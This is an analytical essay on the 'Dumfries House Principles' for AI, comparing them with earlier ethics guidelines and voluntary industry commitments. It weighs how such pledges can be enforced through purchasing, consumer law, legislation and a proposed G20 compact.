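LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the "signatories" of the Dumfries House Principles, but Ditchley hasn't published any signatures. Until it does, the Accord and the Seoul commitments are better evidence of what a particular company has agreed to.

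### Which themes recur

The best-known survey of AI principles is *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), in which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena analysed 84 documents from companies, governments and other organisations. No theme appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and taking responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Documents that used the same words often differed on what the words meant and who had to act on them.

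Later lists look similar. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* collects several from around the world. New Zealand's covers fairness, reliability, security and privacy, transparency, human oversight and wellbeing. The headings of Brazil's national strategy are almost the same as the OECD's, which suggests that a voluntary text can spread because others can reuse it instead of writing their own. A bill that the Brazilian government introduced in 2023 went further than most principles by including full reparation for damage, whereas none of the Dumfries House headings mentions compensation.

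The Dumfries House headings clearly cover safety, transparency and accountability, which are three of the five common themes. They cover fairness only in the sense of sharing benefits and burdens. In most earlier texts, fairness mainly means that AI should not discriminate, for instance that a face recognition system should not misidentify black people more often than white people. A police force could share the benefits of face recognition widely and still arrest people the system had misidentified.

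Privacy doesn't appear in the headings. This is surprising because the text covers AI in health, education and security, and companies with access to millions of private conversations helped to write it. The practical implications may deal with privacy and discrimination. The participants may also have thought that data protection and equality law already covered them, although safety and employment have headings even though there is plenty of law on those too.

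### What is unusual

Progress comes first in every published list of the Principles. *King Charles Releases his "Dumfries House Principles" for Artificial Intelligence* (Worrall, 2026), a post on a blog sceptical about climate policy, quotes the heading on people and the environment as number 3 and the heading on fair shares as number 8. Those numbers match the order in Thesis9's list, so prudence is probably number 2.

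Starting with AI's benefits is fairly common. The Bletchley Declaration begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities", and the OECD's first principle is about growth and wellbeing. But the Bletchley governments wrote that AI "has the potential" to improve people's lives, which leaves room for it to make them worse, and the OECD asks people to pursue good outcomes. The Dumfries House heading, by contrast, asserts that AI is an essential engine of human progress. A critic who thinks the world could do without more powerful AI for a while would have to reject the first sentence of the Principles, but could accept the first sentence of the Asilomar text, which asks researchers to create "beneficial intelligence". The heading's wording may matter more than its position, because nothing in the published lists gives earlier principles priority over later ones.

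Fewer of the earlier texts emphasise the environment. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of their 84 documents. It has since become more common. UNESCO made flourishing ecosystems one of its four core values, and the OECD strengthened its wording in 2024. But the Seoul commitments leave the subject out, and no report of the White House Accord mentions it. The environmental emphasis of the Dumfries House text is therefore unusual mainly among texts that frontier developers have helped to write. Its reported warning about building data centres without the local community is more specific than the environmental language in most earlier texts, and reflects a dispute that had hardly begun when UNESCO's experts were writing.

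The Dumfries House Principles also give work more attention than earlier sets usually do. In the 2019 survey, concerns about jobs mostly came under "solidarity", which appeared in just six documents. UNESCO and the OECD both cover jobs, but they address governments. The Dumfries House heading covers the quality of work as well as its quantity, so a company can fall short of it without making anyone unemployed.

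The Dumfries House Principles reportedly state that technical power gives no one a right to govern. The earlier Asilomar Principles state that those who control highly advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes that a healthy society depends on, not subvert them. A company that ran a country's benefits system better than officials did could claim to be improving civic processes, but under the Dumfries House statement it could not use that success as a claim to rule. I expect the companies to find this easy to accept in 2026, when none of them openly wants to govern anything, though the statement would be most useful if that changed.

 

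The Dumfries House Principles is the only one of these eight texts with a heading on the physical world. The OECD's definition of an AI system includes systems that influence "physical or virtual environments", so each of its principles applies to robots without a separate statement. The definition is a tidier way to cover robots, but robot makers are more likely to notice a heading.

### "Machina Carta"

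The Times's nickname uses *machina*, Latin for "machine", to turn Magna Carta, the "great charter", into a charter for machines. According to Thesis9, supporters like the name because they want a text that people can cite to hold AI to account, as earlier generations cited Magna Carta against kings.

In 1215 a group of barons rebelled against King John, the most powerful person in the country, captured London and forced him at Runnymede to accept the limits in Magna Carta. For the Dumfries House Principles, a king with little power of his own invited powerful people to a country house in 2026, and they helped write the limits on themselves. A modern equivalent of the barons' revolt would be closer to a strike by AI researchers or a law that the AI companies had fought against.

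Magna Carta also had a means of enforcement. Clause 61 let a council of 25 barons seize the King's castles and lands if he broke the charter and failed to put things right. The Dumfries House Principles contain no comparable power to seize property, such as data centres.

Magna Carta was also more precise. It promised that no free man would be imprisoned except by the lawful judgment of his equals or the law of the land, and it ordered the removal of fish traps from the Thames. Anyone walking along the river could see whether a trap was still there, which would be much easier than judging whether a company had been prudent.

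The comparison with Magna Carta works quite well in one less flattering respect. The barons wrote mainly for people like themselves, and most of the charter's protections for "free men" left out the unfree peasants who made up much of the population. Ditchley hasn't disclosed whether anyone at the autumn talks spoke for patients, junior workers or people who live near data centres.

Magna Carta's early history is also a reason not to judge the Principles too soon. The barons obtained the charter by threats, but the Pope annulled it after about ten weeks and England fell into civil war. It survived because later governments reissued it. Henry III did so in 1225 in return for a tax he needed, and Edward I confirmed it as law in 1297. AI companies also need things from governments, including planning permission, electricity and public contracts, and a government could ask for some of the Dumfries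 House promises in exchange.

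## Reactions, and whether voluntary principles change what companies do

To hold a company to the Dumfries House Principles, a government would first have to show that the company had accepted them. According to a BBC headline, tech giants agreed to ten rules, and Thesis9 writes that companies "have put their names to" the text. Faisal also uses the word "agreed", but reports that there is no list of signatories. Royal sources reportedly treat a company's help with the drafting and its presence at the reception as voluntary support.

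"Agreed" could mean that a chief executive approved the final version, or only that someone on the policy team sent comments and didn't object at the end. The drafting was confidential, so outsiders can't tell which. A company that later found one of the principles inconvenient could truthfully say it had never signed anything.

The Principles are not a contract either. Under English law, the parties to a contract must intend to be legally bound, and each must give something in return for the other's promise. Neither happened here. If a hospital refused to let a patient appeal to a human, she couldn't sue it for breaking the Principles, though she might have a claim under data protection law. Companies don't have to report on what they have done, and nobody is responsible for monitoring them.

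Any chief executive could make their company's position clear by publishing a list of the principles it accepts, the products they apply to and the date of its first progress report. The Ditchley Foundation could collect these statements. Its director, James Arroyo, promised to keep supporting international efforts on AI "with a range of partners", but didn't mention tracking what companies do.

### Reactions to the Principles

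Much of the early praise came from people whose organisations had helped with the text. Demis Hassabis called the Principles an "important initiative", partly because they ask how countries can work together to realise AI's benefits, The Straits Times reported. According to Thesis9, he also said they start to tackle questions that cannot be left to technologists alone. George Osborne thanked the King for helping to secure a "brighter, safer future". His welcome did OpenAI no harm and may have helped it, because the governments he deals with are more likely to buy from a company they consider responsible.

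Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, called the Principles "timely", ABC News reported. In 2019 his foundation launched a similar effort, the Contract for the Web, which set out nine principles for governments, companies and citizens and had support from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Backers that couldn't show they were acting on it risked removal from the list, a stronger penalty than the Dumfries House companies face. But the foundation closed in 2024, which left that threat with little force.

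Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI spoke to the Associated Press before the Principles were published, so he commented on Britain's role and not on the Principles. He said that Britain doesn't lead the world in AI, "but we are a voice", and that it has long played a big part in international discussions.

Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, was the most critical of the well-known people who welcomed the text. By Thesis9's account, he told the BBC that recent security threats show that companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. He also criticised governments for courting AI companies with incentives while the companies warn about the risks of their own products. A minister who wants a company to build a data centre in a struggling town has a reason not to threaten that company with a strict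 new law.

Press criticism has mostly been about enforcement. Thesis9 expects users to notice little difference in the short term. Faisal thinks the effect will depend on how far companies build the Principles into their engineering and governance. The King said that the text was not, and could never be, the final word on such a fast-moving subject. Reactions from patients' groups, trade unions and people who live near data centres would be more useful than more statements of welcome from executives, because these people would know whether the practical implications address their problems.

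### The objection and the reply

Critics of voluntary pledges argue that companies choose promises they can easily keep, look responsible for making them, and tell lawmakers that the industry is already dealing with the problem, which gives politicians an excuse to put off legislation.

Supporters reply that a public text gives other people a standard to cite. If a company that welcomed the Principles then designed a chatbot to manipulate children, journalists could point out the contradiction. An engineer who objected to the design could cite principles the company had publicly praised, which is easier than appealing to her own conscience. Thesis9 makes a version of this argument and adds that much depends on whether anyone holds the companies to the text.

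Some evidence suggests that companies use voluntary agreements to argue against legal duties. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposing that the state treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had a reasonable argument, since meeting several overlapping sets of rules costs money without necessarily making anyone safer. But the proposal would have let companies replace a duty under state law with a voluntary agreement.

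Pledges don't always prevent laws, however. The EU passed its AI Act while companies were signing a series of voluntary pledges, and California passed a law on frontier AI the month after OpenAI's letter. The Dumfries House Principles are also hard to blame for the lack of a British law, because the government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models and hadn't done so by the time the King first invited anyone to Dumfries House.

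Outside AI, England's policy on sugar allows a rough comparison of voluntary and compulsory measures. The government asked food companies to cut the sugar in products such as cakes and breakfast cereals by 20% between 2015 and 2020, and taxed sugary soft drinks from 2018. According to the *Sugar reduction programme* report for those years (Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, 2022), average sugar fell by 3.5% in the foods under the voluntary target and by 46% in the drinks under the tax. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because manufacturers can replace sugar with sweetener much more easily in drinks than in cakes. Even so, the food companies achieved less than a fifth of the cut the government asked for, despite having a numerical target and a deadline, which the Dumfries House headings lack.

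### How companies kept their 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. All six companies that Ditchley names were among the 16.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against detailed criteria for each commitment. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

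The companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. The researchers could score only public information, and companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret. If two companies had identical defences but only one described them, that company would score much higher. The study therefore measures whether the public can tell that a company kept its promise, which it may have done without disclosing the evidence. An independent auditor could solve much of this problem by inspecting the defences and publishing only a conclusion.

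The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. OpenAI was already testing its models with outside experts before 2023, so some of its 83% is for things it would have done anyway. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare each company's behaviour before and after it signed, and compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. The second comparison is difficult because almost every large American developer signed.

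I think the average of 52% is still bad news for the Dumfries House Principles. The White House commitments had named signatories and more specific promises, yet outsiders could confirm only about half of what the researchers looked for.

### How companies kept their Seoul commitments

When 16 companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said they had set a "precedent for global standards on AI safety", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes* (2024). The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, so it was easy to see who missed the deadline. xAI, for example, had only a draft by then. It then missed its own deadline for a final version, which it published that August.

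Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Twenty companies had signed the commitments, but only 12 had published a framework, including all six that Ditchley names. The researchers, from the French nonprofit SaferAI, based their 65 criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them.

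The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting what competitors already do, which makes it harder for them to claim that the standard is unrealistic.

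The assessment covers what the companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company could score below a careless one that wrote a longer framework. The criteria are also demanding for a young industry. An airline can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Companies may have revised their frameworks since the assessment.

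Still, the Seoul commitments probably changed what some companies did. Before the summit, only a few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published safety frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia published theirs afterwards, around the deadline. The most likely reason is that the companies had promised a particular document by a particular date, and anyone could check whether it existed. The commitments had less effect on the quality of the frameworks, which each company could judge for itself.

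To score companies on the Dumfries House Principles in the same way, researchers would first have to decide what the Principles require. A university or campaign group could do that. For the reported right of appeal, it might ask whether a company's contracts oblige customers to offer one, how long an appeal takes, and how many people win. Publishing these questions before scoring anyone would give companies a chance to improve and to object to any question they thought unfair.

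### Reputation and staff pressure

Companies that welcome voluntary principles can be embarrassed by accusations that they broke them. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

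Supporters of the Dumfries House Principles hope for this kind of scrutiny, and Google's earlier promise gave the politicians a basis for their accusation. But the Seoul text set no deadline for each model's report, so Google could deny the breach. When it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a safety report at once. The letter may have helped, but new EU rules on general-purpose models had also taken effect in the meantime.

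Staff can sometimes influence a company more than politicians can, because a company can't easily replace its best researchers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, including a promise not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, without needing anyone's permission or facing a penalty. A shared text is a little harder to abandon because one company can't rewrite it alone, but a company can quietly stop mentioning it.

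### Purchasing rules

A government can make a voluntary standard a condition of its own contracts without passing a law. Britain did this with Cyber Essentials, a set of basic protections against hacking that it launched as a voluntary scheme in 2014. Within months, suppliers that wanted government contracts involving certain sensitive data had to be certified under the scheme.

The health service could do the same with the Dumfries House text. A contract for software that ranks patients for treatment could require the supplier to support appeals to a human, keep a record of each recommendation and report how often staff overturn them. If the supplier failed to do so, the health service could withhold payment. The contract would need these details because "human accountability must hold" is too vague to enforce.

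Purchasing can also discourage companies from keeping to principles. In February 2026 President Trump told US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A company that kept to the reported rule that only people may decide to kill could lose a very large customer. Smaller buyers can't fully make up for that loss, but if several governments put the same rule in their contracts, companies that kept to it would at least win some business.

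### Consumer law

Consumer law can make a voluntary promise enforceable if a company uses it to attract customers. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a commitment in a code of conduct can count as misleading if the company has told consumers that the code binds it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not just an aspiration. Regulators can act if the breach would also lead an average consumer to buy something they otherwise wouldn't.

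Most of the Dumfries House headings would fail this test. "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design", for example, is an aspiration. A company that advertised "you can always appeal to a human within 14 days, as the Dumfries House Principles require" would be making a firm promise that a regulator could check, even though the Principles contain no such time limit. The same directive bans companies from falsely claiming to have signed a code. Ditchley has published no signatures, so a company that advertised itself as a signatory of the Principles would be taking a risk. In Britain, the competition regulator can now fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

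Consumer law may also cover statements made outside advertising. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of using factories that mistreated workers, and the company defended itself in press releases and letters to universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike, claiming that its defence was false. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that such statements could be commercial speech, so the state's consumer laws could apply to them. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, and no court decided whether its statements were true. A company that told customers it followed the Principles could face a similar claim in California. It might respond by following them more carefully, or by removing definite statements from its website.

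### Adoption into law

Lawmakers can also make a voluntary practice mandatory. The clearest case in AI is the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Those fines are small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but the state's attorney general can now sue a developer that ignores its own framework. The voluntary stage probably made the law easier to pass, because companies had already written frameworks and could hardly argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

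Britain has also used a compromise between voluntary and compulsory rules. In 1992 a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code on how boards should run companies. Companies didn't have to follow it, but the London Stock Exchange made listed companies disclose whether they did and explain any departure. Parliament could make large AI developers do the same with the Dumfries House Principles. A company could then reject the principle on data centres, for example, but it would have to give its reasons publicly, so investors and customers could judge them. But companies can give bland explanations, as many did under the Cadbury code's successors.

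### The California lawsuit

A case in San Francisco may show whether courts will hold AI companies to what their leaders say. Nonprofits including Public Citizen, an American consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November 2026, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

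The warnings help show that the companies knew the danger, but knowing that a product is dangerous doesn't make it unlawful to build. Car manufacturers know that some of their customers will die in crashes. California courts have often decided whether a practice is unfair by weighing the harm it does against the reasons for it. That would be very difficult here, because the court would have to compare an uncertain chance of catastrophe with medicines that nobody has invented yet.

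The nonprofits must also show that they have lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations when it let a doctors' association sue an insurer over a policy, because the association had spent staff time responding to it. The companies can still argue that these groups exist to campaign against AI, so the time they spend on it isn't a loss. They can also argue that California's legislators chose to regulate frontier AI through safety reports, and that a judge shouldn't impose a ban they didn't pass.

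The nonprofits sued three weeks before the Principles appeared, but could still try to use the document as evidence. If it treats "potential existential risks" as something developers must deal with, a lawyer could ask why a company that helped to write it kept building stronger models. The company could answer that it never signed, or that it was dealing with the risk by testing its models. Two of the five defendants, Meta and SpaceX, are not among the companies Ditchley names.

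No court has yet tested these arguments. If the nonprofits win, voluntary statements will become much more powerful, but executives may stop giving honest warnings. Governments and the public would then know less about the risks. A better rule would penalise companies for failing to act on a danger they had found, whether or not they had talked about it.

### Andy Burnham's plan for the G20

The British government wants an agreement between countries. On 30 November Andy Burnham warned a committee of MPs about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people directing it. He said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If each model designed the next, developers might no longer understand their models or be able to guarantee control of them.

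He was not entirely consistent about how close the danger is. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said the world was "approaching" a tipping point, but he told the MPs, "We're at the tipping point". The AI Security Institute was more careful, saying it believes, but is not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

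Burnham also pointed to a cyber-attack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline. He said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators didn't yet know who they were. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then advised people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks. The attack is good evidence that criminals or hostile states can misuse AI, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

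Burnham wants the G20's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. It would have four guardrails:

| Proposed guardrail | Closest Dumfries House heading | What countries would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Human accountability where stakes are ultimate | Which tests show that a model is under control, and who can order a shutdown |
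| Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Safe, honest and transparent by design | Which incidents count, and how many hours developers have to report them |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | None | Who the experts are, and whether they can examine unreleased models |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors | AI must serve human beings and the environment | Which uses to forbid, and how to stop people from copying dangerous models |

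The Compact is more ambitious than the Principles in two ways. It calls for human control, whereas the Dumfries House heading mentions only accountability, and it would let outsiders check what developers do. But it is still an outline. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detail on international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

Until there is an agreement, Burnham is also relying on voluntary cooperation. He has asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the Institute. He spoke to Hassabis and Dario Amodei the weekend before his warning, and planned to speak to Sam Altman. The government has set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, and its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services, such as energy and water companies, report serious attacks within 24 hours. The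 government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Some in Parliament want stronger oversight at home sooner.

Britain has good reason to seek an international agreement first, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a strict British law might persuade companies to move their research elsewhere without making it safer. But if Britain waits for an agreement in November 2027 and then takes a year to pass a law, it won't have one until the end of 2028. A single large country could delay it further by refusing to agree. Britain could reduce this risk by passing now the parts that don't depend on other countries, such as a duty on developers to report serious incidents to the AI Security Institute.

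### The position of the US

The US is the main obstacle to the plan. At a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, it urged other members to avoid new rules for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported that a White House official said the US would also press them not to create new oversight bodies. Later that month, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

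China's public position is closer to Britain's. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the stance of China's leader, Xi Jinping. In November Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's call doesn't show that China would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, and American officials may suspect that he wants to slow the US down. Britain could test his sincerity by asking China to accept the third guardrail first.

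*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. ABC News puts the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American equivalent gets. Burnham has offered the Institute's help to other countries, which could be valuable to a government that has no one able to test a frontier model.

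The US accepts some checks on developers. The White House's accord with six companies provides for outside auditors, and Trump's officials object mainly to new international rules and institutions. Countries might therefore be able to agree that each will have its auditors inspect its own companies, using the same tests, and share the results. This would need no new international body. But a government could tell its auditors to be lenient with a national champion, so other countries would want to repeat some of the tests.

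Even a successful summit would at first produce another voluntary text, because the G20 can't make laws and its members have to put what they agree into practice at home. In 2021 its leaders backed a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals. Britain and the EU passed laws to collect it, but the US objected to parts of the scheme, and in January 2026 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from most of it. An AI agreement with a similar exemption would not cover most of the companies Burnham is worried about.

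If the US stayed out, Britain, the EU and others could still require outside testing before a company sold a model in their markets, and few American companies would want to lose those customers. But a rule on sales would not cover a model that a company used only in its own offices in California, and that is where recursive self-improvement would probably begin. To cover those models, other countries would need the US government's cooperation or a promise from the companies.
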